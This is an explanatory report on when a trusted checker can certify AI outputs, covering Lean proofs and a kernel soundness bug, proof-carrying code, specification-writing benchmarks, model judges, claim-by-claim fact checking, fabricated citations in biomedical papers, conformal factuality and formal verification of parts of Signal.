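# AI outputs that a trusted checker cannot certify

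## What is a certificate, and why do most AI outputs lack one?

In computer science, a certificate is evidence that comes with an output and lets a checker confirm a stated property of that output with much less work than it took to produce. Certificates let people use the work of a producer they have no reason to trust, such as a stranger's program or an AI system. The producer supplies both the output and the certificate. A trusted checker, which is a program or procedure small and well understood enough to rely on, accepts or rejects them regardless of how the producer arrived at the output. Certificates exist for some mathematical proofs and some properties of software. Most AI outputs, including prose, scientific claims, designed molecules, forecasts and advice, come without one, and for many of them no certificate is possible.

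Factoring is the simplest case. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117, a program has to try divisors until one fits. To check the answer 1009 × 1013, it multiplies once. If the number has six hundred digits and is the product of two large primes, no published method for ordinary computers can find the factors in practice, but multiplying them to check the answer still takes a fraction of a second.

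The phrase "greater than 1" is part of the specification, the precise statement of what counts as an acceptable output. Without it, the checker would accept 1 × 1,022,117, which is correct but useless. If the user needed prime factors, checking the multiplication would not be enough, because a correct product does not show that 1009 is prime.

A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification. It may still reject a correct answer that comes with faulty evidence, and the user then has to discard that answer because they can't tell it from a wrong one. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) require that the evidence be trivial to check and that there be a simple argument that evidence which passes implies a correct output. One of their degenerate cases is a complete log of a program's run, which is easy to replay but shows only what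 the program did, so the user would still have to prove the program correct. The other is testing the output directly against the specification, which needs no further argument but can amount to solving the original problem again.

A formal proof applies the same idea to long arguments. The author, human or machine, writes the theorem and each step in a language with fixed rules. The checker confirms that every line is an axiom, an assumption of the theorem or a consequence of earlier lines under one of the rules. In Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to write such proofs, a core program called the kernel does the checking. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, then an unreleased model, had solved ten long-standing problems. The company published Lean proofs of all ten alongside a 249-page manuscript (Quartz, 2026), so someone who cannot follow the manuscript can still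 run the checker on the proofs.

### Proof-carrying code and the trusted base

McConnell and colleagues trace the checking of single results to al-Khwarizmi's partial test for multiplications, but the practice of having an untrusted supplier attach a proof to its product comes from proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) used it to let an operating system run packet filters, short programs that pick out network traffic for an application, without trusting whoever wrote them. The operating system's designers publish a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the machine code obeys it. The system derives the statement to be proved from the code itself, then checks that the attached proof proves it. If the supplier tampers with the code, the proof will usually be of the wrong statement, and the altered code passes only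 if it is still safe. The checker took about five pages of C. For four filters of 8 to 47 instructions, generating a proof took roughly 5 to 10 seconds when the programmer did not have to step in, while checking one took 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds, several thousand times faster. The policy covered memory access, reserved registers and termination, but not whether a filter picked out the right packets, so a safe filter that discarded every packet its user wanted would have passed. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) explains that a cryptographic signature is a weaker substitute because it shows who made the code, and trusted people also make mistakes or act maliciously.

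A user who relies on certificates still has to trust everything that must be right for a certificate to mean what it says. This trusted base consists of the checker, the specification, the assumptions and the input data. In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which are written to mislead. For high-risk cases, they recommend that the user write the theorem statement personally, in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that it proves the theorem the user wrote. The user still relies on Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator's own code, and assumes that no bug affects all the checkers at once and that the theorem statement contains no human error.

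In July 2026, a bug caused Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, to accept a false proof. According to the developers' post-mortem, which skybrian posted as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about sequences of whole numbers, on 25 July. The file contained none of the placeholders that mark a gap in a Lean proof, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. Their release note, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in The Lean Language Reference, says that the exploit worked even through comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate flaw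 in nanoda.

This seems less alarming than it may sound. The fault was in one identifiable program, and because that program is small, people could find and repair the fault quickly. Additional independent checkers make a shared failure less likely. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes one that can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, though it runs 20 to 50% slower than the original.

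A mismatch between what a certificate covers and what readers think it covers is harder to repair. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid motion, as a paper with a Lean proof. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. If he is right, the theorem is proved, but the certificate does not support the argument people read in the paper.

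### Where certification fails

Factoring, formal proof and packet filtering each have an agreed specification and evidence that fits in a file. Checking that evidence takes much less work than producing it. The checker also has access to every fact on which the verdict depends, because its input includes the number, the theorem or the machine code itself.

Often an AI output lacks a certificate because the task has no specification. Nobody has written down precisely what makes a summary of a public inquiry fair, or an explanation clear. A program can count a summary's words and compare its names with a list, but a bad summary can pass both tests. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program for which every input is valid has a certifying counterpart that runs at most a constant factor slower, provided that someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. So certificates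 are always available in principle for a large class of computations. Most AI outputs cannot meet the condition, because correctness cannot be proved without a specification.

In other cases people can state the specification exactly, but the relevant facts lie in a laboratory or the field. "This compound dissolves in water at 20 °C" is precise, but a program that reads a report of the measurement only compares text with text, and an invented table of results can be perfectly consistent. For forecasts, the facts lie in the future. Sometimes competent judges who have all the facts disagree about what is acceptable, so a checker built to match one of them would be wrong according to another.

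Certification also has limits in pure computation, though they matter less here. McConnell and colleagues give the example of running a given program and reporting its result, on the promise that the program eventually stops. An ordinary interpreter can do that. A certifying version would have to finish on every input with evidence either that the promise was false or that the result is right. That would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. For other problems, a certificate exists but takes a lot of computation to produce. A program can test in time proportional to a network's size whether the network stays connected after losing any two nodes, but the best certifying method that the survey describes needs time proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

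Some outputs take a lot of work to check, while others cannot be checked by anyone from the file alone. Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose are of the first kind. In early 2026 eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Later models have solved much harder problems, but reading their proofs still takes work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about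 OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and people have to check the rest by reading them.

Everything a referee needs to judge a complete proof is in the manuscript and the published mathematics behind it. More experts, more time or a translation into Lean would settle whether the proof is correct, and AI systems are making such translations easier. But reading can't establish whether a compound dissolves in water if nobody has tested it. Faster checkers and better models help a great deal when checking takes a lot of work, but when the evidence doesn't exist yet, they help only indirectly, for instance by suggesting which experiment to run.

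### An example: advice to a water utility

Suppose an AI system sends a water utility a report advising it to adopt a new corrosion inhibitor, an additive that slows the release of lead from old pipes. Another AI system designed the additive. The case and its figures are fictitious.

In the report, the first year's cost is $350,975. A dose of 2 milligrams per litre and a flow of 55 million litres a day require 110 kilograms of additive a day, or 40,150 kilograms a year. At $6.50 a kilogram, that costs $260,975, and new pumps add $90,000. A checker can redo this arithmetic instantly and, with access to the utility's meter records, confirm the flow. Neither check shows whether the list of costs is complete. If the author left out the extra water sampling that a new additive would require, the total is too low even though the arithmetic is correct. An engineer could find the omission by going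 through the project item by item, so completeness can be checked, but it takes more work.

The report also quotes the regulation on water additives. Given the official text, a checker can confirm that the words match, the clause number is right and the version is in force. Whether the clause applies to this compound is a legal question. Another clause may create an exception, or the quotation may stop just before an inconvenient condition. A lawyer can examine these issues because the relevant law is written down, but two lawyers may disagree where the wording is vague.

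The whole proposal depends on the claim that the compound halves lead release. If the report includes a table of measurements, say an average of 12 micrograms per litre before treatment and 6 after, a checker can confirm that 6 is half of 12 and that the averages follow from the individual readings, but not that anyone took the readings or that the test pipes resembled the utility's own. A laboratory's digital signature would establish where the table came from but not whether its contents are true, for the reason Necula gave about code. The utility needs to test the compound on sections of its own pipe with its own water, and the file cannot replace that test.

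The dosing controller, the software that sets how much inhibitor enters the water, is the part most like a packet filter. Its supplier could attach a proof that the program never commands a dose above 3 milligrams per litre, whatever the flow meter reads, and a small checker could verify that proof. The proof would not show that the meter is accurate, that the pump delivers the commanded amount or that 3 milligrams per litre is a safe ceiling. To prove anything about lead at the tap, the supplier would need a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world responds to an action, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

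The report forecasts that the compound's price will stay below $7 a kilogram until the end of 2031. A checker can rerun the calculation on the same price data and confirm that the forecast names a quantity, a threshold and a date, so that someone can score it later. No amount of checking today can establish whether the forecast is right, because that depends on future prices.

That leaves the recommendation to adopt the inhibitor. If the utility set a rule in advance, such as adopting any inhibitor that cuts lead release by at least 40% and costs less than $400,000 in its first year, a checker could confirm that the report's figures satisfy it. The recommendation would then be as reliable as those figures, including the reduction in lead release, which only a pipe test can measure. Without such a rule, two experienced engineers could disagree about the same successful test. One might give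 more weight to the present inhibitor's years of service and the other to the lead that people keep drinking while the utility waits, without either making an error that a checker could identify.

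## Why is there no specification for open-ended text?

People who ask an AI system for a summary, an essay or medical advice rarely supply a rule for judging the answer. They may recognise a good answer when they read it, but a checker needs a rule that specifies beforehand which answers count as good. Without an agreed rule, even two engineers with the same report and test results can disagree about a corrosion inhibitor.

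*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of all outputs that meet a specification its acceptable set. Outputs can be checkable even when this set is large. A theorem can have infinitely many correct Lean proofs, for example, and the kernel can still check whether a given file is one of them. Open-ended text is harder to check because the request does not determine which texts belong to the set.

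### What the request leaves out

Suppose someone asks for a one-page summary of a 300-page inquiry into a fictitious ferry accident. A specification would have to state which findings the page must contain, how far each can be simplified before it becomes false, how much space the shipping company's defence deserves, and which technical terms the reader knows. A minister drafting new rules needs the recommendations and their cost. A bereaved family may care most about what the crew did in the last ten minutes, which the minister can skip. The request is the same in both cases, but a page that serves one reader well can fail the other.

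Medical advice depends even more on unstated facts. The right answer to "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" varies with the person's age, kidney function, other medicines and possible pregnancy, and with whether the headache came on suddenly. A specification would have to list these facts and define which of them call for a warning or a referral. It would also have to set how much risk to the stomach is acceptable for the relief. The patient can supply the facts if asked, but the acceptable risk is a preference, and two patients with identical records may differ on it. Nearly everything that matters in an essay depends on preference. An examiner may want the standard arguments set out in order, while a magazine editor would reject the same essay as predictable.

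Some requirements, such as a word limit or the mention of a maximum dose, are easy to write down, but someone still has to translate each one into a test a machine can run, and the translation can be wrong. The requirements that are harder to write down tend to be the ones the reader cares about.

### Does hidden context rule out a perfect checker?

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns this dependence on context into a claim about what checkers can do. A task there has a visible input X, a target output Y and a hidden context C that affects Y but does not appear in X. H(Y) measures how uncertain the target is before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. The ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the input resolves. The remainder has two parts:

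1 − R* = δr + δu

The first part, δr, comes from context that someone could supply, such as the patient's kidney function. The second, δu, comes from context that has no fixed value, such as taste. According to Majumdar, both are zero for formal proofs, only δr is positive for medical diagnosis, and δu is positive for creative writing and open-ended advice.

According to the paper's proposition, no deterministic verifier can be right every time when δu is positive. Such a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same input and output. For a given input, it therefore accepts a fixed set of outputs, but the set that people accept changes from one evaluator to the next. The verifier must then misjudge some output for some evaluator.

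As stated, the proposition is too strong. δu measures variation in what evaluators would write, but the proof depends on variation in what they would accept. Suppose one editor would write headline A and another would write headline B, but both would accept either. The editor's taste determines which headline appears, so δu is positive, yet a verifier that accepts only A and B never makes a mistake. The proof works if we assume directly that the acceptable set varies with something the checker cannot see. That assumption is reasonable for the ferry summary, but the conclusion is then close to a restatement of it.

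Even the repaired version rules out only a perfect verifier, so a verifier could still be nearly always right. If 95% of readers would accept a summary, a verifier that accepts it is wrong for the other 5%. A verifier could also still be sound. If it accepted only texts that every evaluator would accept, it would never pass a bad output, though it would reject many that some evaluators would have accepted. In practice nobody can list those universally acceptable texts, and on a divisive subject there may be none.

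A user can also put hidden context into the input, by naming the reader or agreeing to a published style guide. How much this helps depends on how much of the gap is δr, and Majumdar acknowledges that R*, which the split depends on, can't be observed directly. The paper finds that top scores on most writing benchmarks have stalled well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have stalled are near a perfect score. That fits the theory, but weak models or poor scoring could produce the same pattern.

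### Reference answers, rubrics, judges and multiple choice

Developers who need to score open-ended text use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the property that matters. The oldest proxy is a reference answer, which a person writes in advance and a program compares with the output. If a question has 20 equally good answers and the reference is one of them chosen at random, a system that always gives a good answer will match it exactly only 5% of the time. Majumdar shows that rankings based on such matching shift between evaluation runs even when the models stay the same, and recommends several references for each question. Comparing meaning instead of exact words accepts more good answers, but a summary that reverses one finding can still closely resemble the reference.

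A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points attached. For the ibuprofen question, it might award points for asking about other medicines, stating a maximum daily dose and explaining when to seek urgent help. These narrower criteria are easier to grade consistently than "Is this good advice?" An answer gets full marks if the grader thinks it meets every criterion, but it can still recommend a dangerous combination of medicines that the rubric's author never thought of.

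The grader is now often another language model. A model judge costs little to run and can grade around the clock, but it isn't a trusted checker in this report's sense, because nobody understands it well enough to predict when it will fail, and it may share the errors of the model it grades. When running code can settle whether it is correct, we can at least measure the judge's accuracy. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether given programs were correct and compared their answers with the results of a demanding test suite. The models scored 0.87 and 0.93 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 on which a high score means accepting most of the correct programs and few of the incorrect ones.

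Prose is usually judged by experts, and experts disagree even on fairly factual questions. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), two reviewers independently sorted the citations in AI-written medical answers into categories such as verifiable, fabricated and too general to trace. They agreed on 80.9% of 157 records, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.702. They settled their disagreements by rechecking bibliographic databases. Reviewers can't look up whether an answer was suitably cautious, so they probably agree less often on that sort of question.

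Another approach is to replace open-ended writing with multiple-choice questions during training. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, to train models to pick the better one. A simple rule compares the chosen letter with the stored label, so the reward is exact. However, the label is still somebody's preference, and the rule never examines a response that the model writes. Training on these questions alone also made the models' own responses much shorter, so the team had to add back a small amount of conventional training with a learned reward model. For the larger model, the combined method beat conventional training by an average of 3.29 points across seven benchmarks. The method therefore seems useful for training, but several of those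 benchmarks use model judges themselves, and the method does not certify the essays that the trained model writes.

### When a model writes the checker

A model that judges individual answers fairly well may still be poor at writing answer keys, rubrics and tests. Chen and colleagues tested this on tasks where the truth was available without a human or model judge. In the simplest task, the model saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted. Across Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose with size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The models could write the rule as a short program almost perfectly, so they had understood it.

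The models did worse on code, because they had to work out the expected behaviour from a prose description. The Qwen models wrote test suites that rejected at least 94% of wrong programs but accepted only 19 to 42% of correct ones. In an audit of 164 suites from one model, 70% ran without crashing but failed the official solution, because the model had computed the expected results incorrectly or invented requirements. Without step-by-step reasoning, suites from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 36% and 44% of correct programs. In a smaller matched test, turning reasoning on raised Opus's rate from 49% to 79% but did not improve GPT-5.1's. The problem may well shrink in newer models, but that result gives little reason to expect it to disappear by itself.

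Reviewing the key afterwards only partly helps, because a reviewer can see a wrong entry but has to think of a missing one. Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of error in lists of synonyms. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models caught 71 to 86% of the wrong entries but only 10 to 15% of the omissions. The largest model recovered 38% of the omissions, but it also made more than five unsupported additions to each error-free list.

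Checking the test suites against outside information, a program already known to be correct, did help. Discarding every suite that rejected that program cut the rate at which the remaining suites rejected good programs from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the suites survived. Running the known program to correct the expected results made many of the others usable, though a developer who already has a correct program often has less need of the tests.

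None of these experiments involved prose, but writing a rubric for medical advice is more like writing tests from a description than restating a rule about double letters. A rubric that omits good answers will penalise them without anyone noticing. Testing the rubric on a clinician's known-good answer before use would be an easy safeguard.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Factual accuracy is the easiest part of text quality to check, and the usual method is to break the text into single claims. A person or model rewrites each sentence as standalone statements, for example by replacing "it" with "the ferry" and "a week earlier" with a date. The checker then looks for evidence about each statement, in the source document or elsewhere, and marks the statement as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. The result may be a percentage or a list of sentences to repair.

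Splitting a long text into separate claims makes it much easier to inspect and shows a reader which claims are unsupported. The percentage of supported claims is less reliable. If 8 of 10 claims are supported and the writer adds ten trivial true ones, the score rises from 80% to 90%, even though both unsupported claims remain. Splitting can also drop a qualification, so that "the drug may help adults" becomes "the drug helps".

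A text can mislead even when each of its claims is true. Suppose the ferry summary reads: "The ferry sailed with a damaged door. An inspector had approved the vessel eight days earlier." Both sentences are true, but the inquiry found that the damage happened after the inspection. A reader would conclude that the inspector had been careless, though no single claim in the list contains that accusation. Checking the claims one by one also misses omissions, because it covers only what the writer included.

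### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

References look like the easiest claims to check, because anyone can search for a title. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who scanned 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, the team kept the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. A language model helped separate invented titles from abbreviated ones, and human reviewers checked the results.

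The audit flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate was around four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, began to climb in mid-2024, and reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers affected rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Review articles, on which clinical guidelines often draw, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

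These counts could be too high or too low. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz puts the system's accuracy at 91%. That figure can't apply to all 97.1 million references, because it would mean almost nine million mistakes. If it is the share of flags that were right, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms. Practical Neurology notes that the validation did not estimate the system's miss rate, the share of fabricated references it let through. The excluded 23% may contain many fabricated references, since a paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own. The audit also could not establish the cause. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, given the 100 to 200 days a paper usually takes to appear, but paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) may have contributed.

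Journals can and should run this kind of search on every submission, but it won't catch everything. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that current tools cannot always detect realistic AI-generated references. Topaz had checked the references in one of his own articles, but an editor still found an invented one that a chatbot had added.

Even a perfect check that a source exists cannot show whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *AI-assisted peer review* describes Walters and Wilder's evaluation of 636 citations in ChatGPT-written literature reviews. GPT-4, which has long been superseded, fabricated 18% of its citations, and 24% of its citations to real works contained substantive errors. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* describes a subtler failure, in which a model applies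 a real finding to another organism or clinical setting. For example, a trial in adults may provide little evidence about children, even though the trial exists and has a valid identifier.

To check whether a source supports a claim, someone has to read the source and decide how far its result extends. A quoted passage speeds this up, but confirming that the words match the source does not show that they justify the conclusion, as with the regulation quoted to the water utility.

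### Conformal factuality

Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024, combines claim-by-claim checking with a statistical guarantee. It deletes the less certain claims from an answer until the rest is probably free of error.

The developer first collects a set of questions, say 99, lets the model answer them and splits the answers into claims. The developer then gives each claim a confidence score, for example based on how often it recurs when the model answers the same question again. Human annotators label every claim true or false. For each answer, the developer records the highest score among its false claims, or zero if it has none. Deleting every claim at or below that score would have left only true ones.

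The developer now has 99 such numbers and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th number, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. When a new question arrives, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold and shows the user the rest.

The guarantee comes from ranking all 100 questions by their highest false score. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the other 99, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. In at least 90 of them, its highest false score does not exceed the threshold, so the system deletes every false claim. The remaining text therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. This holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, although poor scores will make the system delete more true claims.

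This is a real guarantee and requires no understanding of how the model works, but the 90% is an average over all answers. A set of 1,000 medical questions might include 900 about common complaints and 100 about rare diseases. If 5% of the filtered answers about common complaints contain an error, and 55% of those about rare diseases do, then 45 + 55 = 100 answers are faulty. Exactly 90% are free of errors, so the guarantee holds, but a patient with a rare disease receives an answer that is more likely than not to contain one. The patient can't tell from the answer which group it belongs to unless someone has calibrated the groups separately, and even then the guarantee for each group is only an average over that group.

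The average also depends on the new questions resembling the old ones. The average can fail to hold when the developer updates the model, when users start asking about a new drug, or when someone picks questions because the model gets them wrong. "False" means whatever the annotators marked as false. Since the method only deletes claims, it can remove a warning that a patient needed. It can also delete every claim, and the empty answer then counts as a success because it contains no false claims.

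## Can a requirement in plain language be translated into one a machine can check?

Formalisation means translating a requirement or claim from ordinary language into one a machine can check. Once someone has written a requirement formally, an AI system can supply a certificate that its output meets the formal version. No proof can settle whether the formal version matches what the person meant, because that depends on the person's intention. If someone wrote the intention down formally too, the same question would arise about the second statement.

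### A sorting example

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and an engineer formalises the request as "the output is in ascending order". For an output y, this means yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever position i comes before position j. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The proof takes a line or two, and a sound checker will accept it.

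The engineer could add that the output must contain the same values as the input. If that only means that every value appears in both lists, the program may still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to require that each value occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Then only 1, 3, 3 is acceptable, and for whole numbers the specification matches what most people mean by sorting.

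A specification that requires a list of customers to be sorted by age can still leave the order of customers of the same age open. If two customers are both 40, either may come first, but the user may have wanted them to stay in their original order. An engineer can check by showing the user an output that the specification allows and asking whether it is acceptable.

All of these specifications are too weak, meaning they accept outputs the user would reject. A specification can also be too strong. If the engineer had required each number to be greater than the one before, the correct answer 1, 3, 3 would fail. People tend to notice this mistake because they cannot prove that a correct program meets the specification. When the specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and everything looks fine.

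### How well do models write specifications?

Three benchmarks published in 2026 tested whether language models can write faithful specifications, neither too weak nor too strong. Each needed its own way of deciding what counts as faithful, and the scores depend heavily on that choice.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each problem, the models had to write a formal specification of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct, for use with Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The team then ran each specification on an average of about 234 test cases per problem, many of them from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's programs. A specification counted as faithful if it accepted every valid input and correct output in the tests and rejected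 every invalid input and wrong output.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, and three open models on 21.5 to 25.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found three recurring kinds of error. Some specifications left out a guarantee about the input, which can make it impossible to prove that a correct program works. Others rejected correct outputs, in one case because of an overcomplicated condition about merging intervals. The rest accepted incorrect outputs, such as pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for pairs without one.

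Misunderstanding the problems does not explain most of these failures. The team could compare GPT-5.3-Codex's faulty specifications with its ordinary Python programming on 187 problems, and the model had solved 153 of them in Python. When the model judged its own specifications, it also approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

For *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used both expert review and tests to check their specifications. Each of their 1,006 problems comes with a reference specification, a program that the competition site accepts, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof helps show that the specification is not too strong, because the specification accepts the outputs of a program known to work. To find specifications that were too weak, the team generated thousands of wrong outputs for a typical problem and checked whether the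 specification rejected them. They used the same kinds of tests to score specifications written by models. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but correct specifications for only 57.16%.

The tests also showed that 60 reference specifications, about 6% of the benchmark, were too weak, even though human experts had already reviewed them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent. The specification accepted −9 and −8 because it didn't require each answer to be either −1 or a real position. I think this is the most useful result in the three papers for anyone who plans to rely on human review, because the problems were short and precise and the reviewers were looking for this kind of mistake.

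*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing specifications for 164 simple programming problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The best score, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was only 28.05%. A specification counted as faithful only if a model could prove that it accepted the expected output in every one of the problem's test cases, which averaged 756. But the same model could prove this for only 30.49% of the specifications that human experts had written and reviewed. The low score therefore reflects the model's ability to write proofs as much as the quality of the specifications. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof may be the fault of either the specification or the prover, though a successful one is good evidence that the specification is faithful.

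Their check for weak specifications was less demanding. It used ten wrong outputs per problem, and the model attempted a proof only when it had already judged that the specification accepted one of them. No specification that passed the earlier tests failed this one, which may mean that the specifications were precise or that the test was too easy.

Newer models will probably score higher on all three benchmarks. At least one model wrote a passing specification for 86% or more of the Verus-SpecGym problems, so most of the tasks are within reach. But competition problems have unusually exact descriptions and many tests, and a typical request at work has neither. Even for competition problems, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a finite set of tests cannot rule out every error.

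### Mathematical manuscripts with and without Lean proofs

Mathematical claims are the easiest to translate because they are already precise. Even so, what a reader can conclude from one of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 depends on whether it came with a Lean proof.

When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader who runs the checker can conclude that the formal theorem is true, subject to the trusted base. The reader then has to compare that theorem, and every definition it uses, with the claim in the manuscript. This usually takes far less reading than the proof would, but it requires care because familiar symbols can mean something different in Lean. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The identity a − b + b = a fails for a = 2 and b = 3, where the left side is 3. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions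 contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the checker will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to no mathematical object.

A reader also can't conclude that the argument in the manuscript is correct, because the Lean proof may follow a different argument, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper.

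An argument without a Lean proof may well be right, but somebody still needs to check it. OpenAI soon withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That figure is not an estimate of the error rate, since some revisions may have been minor and nobody can referee hundreds of papers so quickly. The reader should treat such a result as a serious claim by a capable but fallible author, and wait for a specialist's review or a formal proof before building on it.

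### Verifying parts of Signal

Software is harder because its users want something less precise than a theorem, such as private messages. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts conversations in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The technical paper, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), lists the properties proved. One is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which lets a conversation become private again after keys are stolen.

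People first worked with an agent to write these properties in Lean, along with a description of how the processor executes each instruction. Other agents then searched for proofs that the compiled program had the properties, and Lean's kernel checked the results. The proofs ran to about 6.5 million lines and relied on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that have to be right. The summary of the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, mentions only "over three million" lines. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification and that the project took four weeks.

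The team also tested whether the specifications could detect real faults by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications are not trivially satisfied, but it can't show that they cover attacks nobody thought of.

The result is impressive, but its scope is narrower than suggested by some reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, which took it to mean that "Signal is safe". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the team verified a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not all of Signal's library. The proofs also rely on assumptions about how low-level cryptographic components behave, according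 to Libnanews' *Signal*. And every theorem would remain true even if spyware on a phone copied a message before the app encrypted it, though the message would no longer be private.

Other projects divide the work between people and machines similarly. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains that AI agents can write most of the proofs without being trusted, because Lean checks every step. People still have to check that the specification matches the published standard and covers the right properties. The project verifies Rust source code, so the team also has to trust the compiler, which DeepMind avoided by verifying machine code. The project does not cover side channels, such as secrets that leak through the time a calculation takes.

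Choosing the right properties can matter more than proving them. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs that parts of a widely used compression library handle memory safely. People approved every change to a specification, and the work exposed a fault in how the code handled empty input. But even a perfect proof of memory safety would not have stopped the best-known attack on this library, a backdoor discovered in 2024, because it got in through the process for building and releasing the software.

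### Company policy as logic

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses formalisation to check a chatbot's answers about a company's rules. An administrator uploads a policy, and a language model translates it into variables and logical rules that the administrator can inspect and test. When the chatbot answers a question, a model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on unstated facts.

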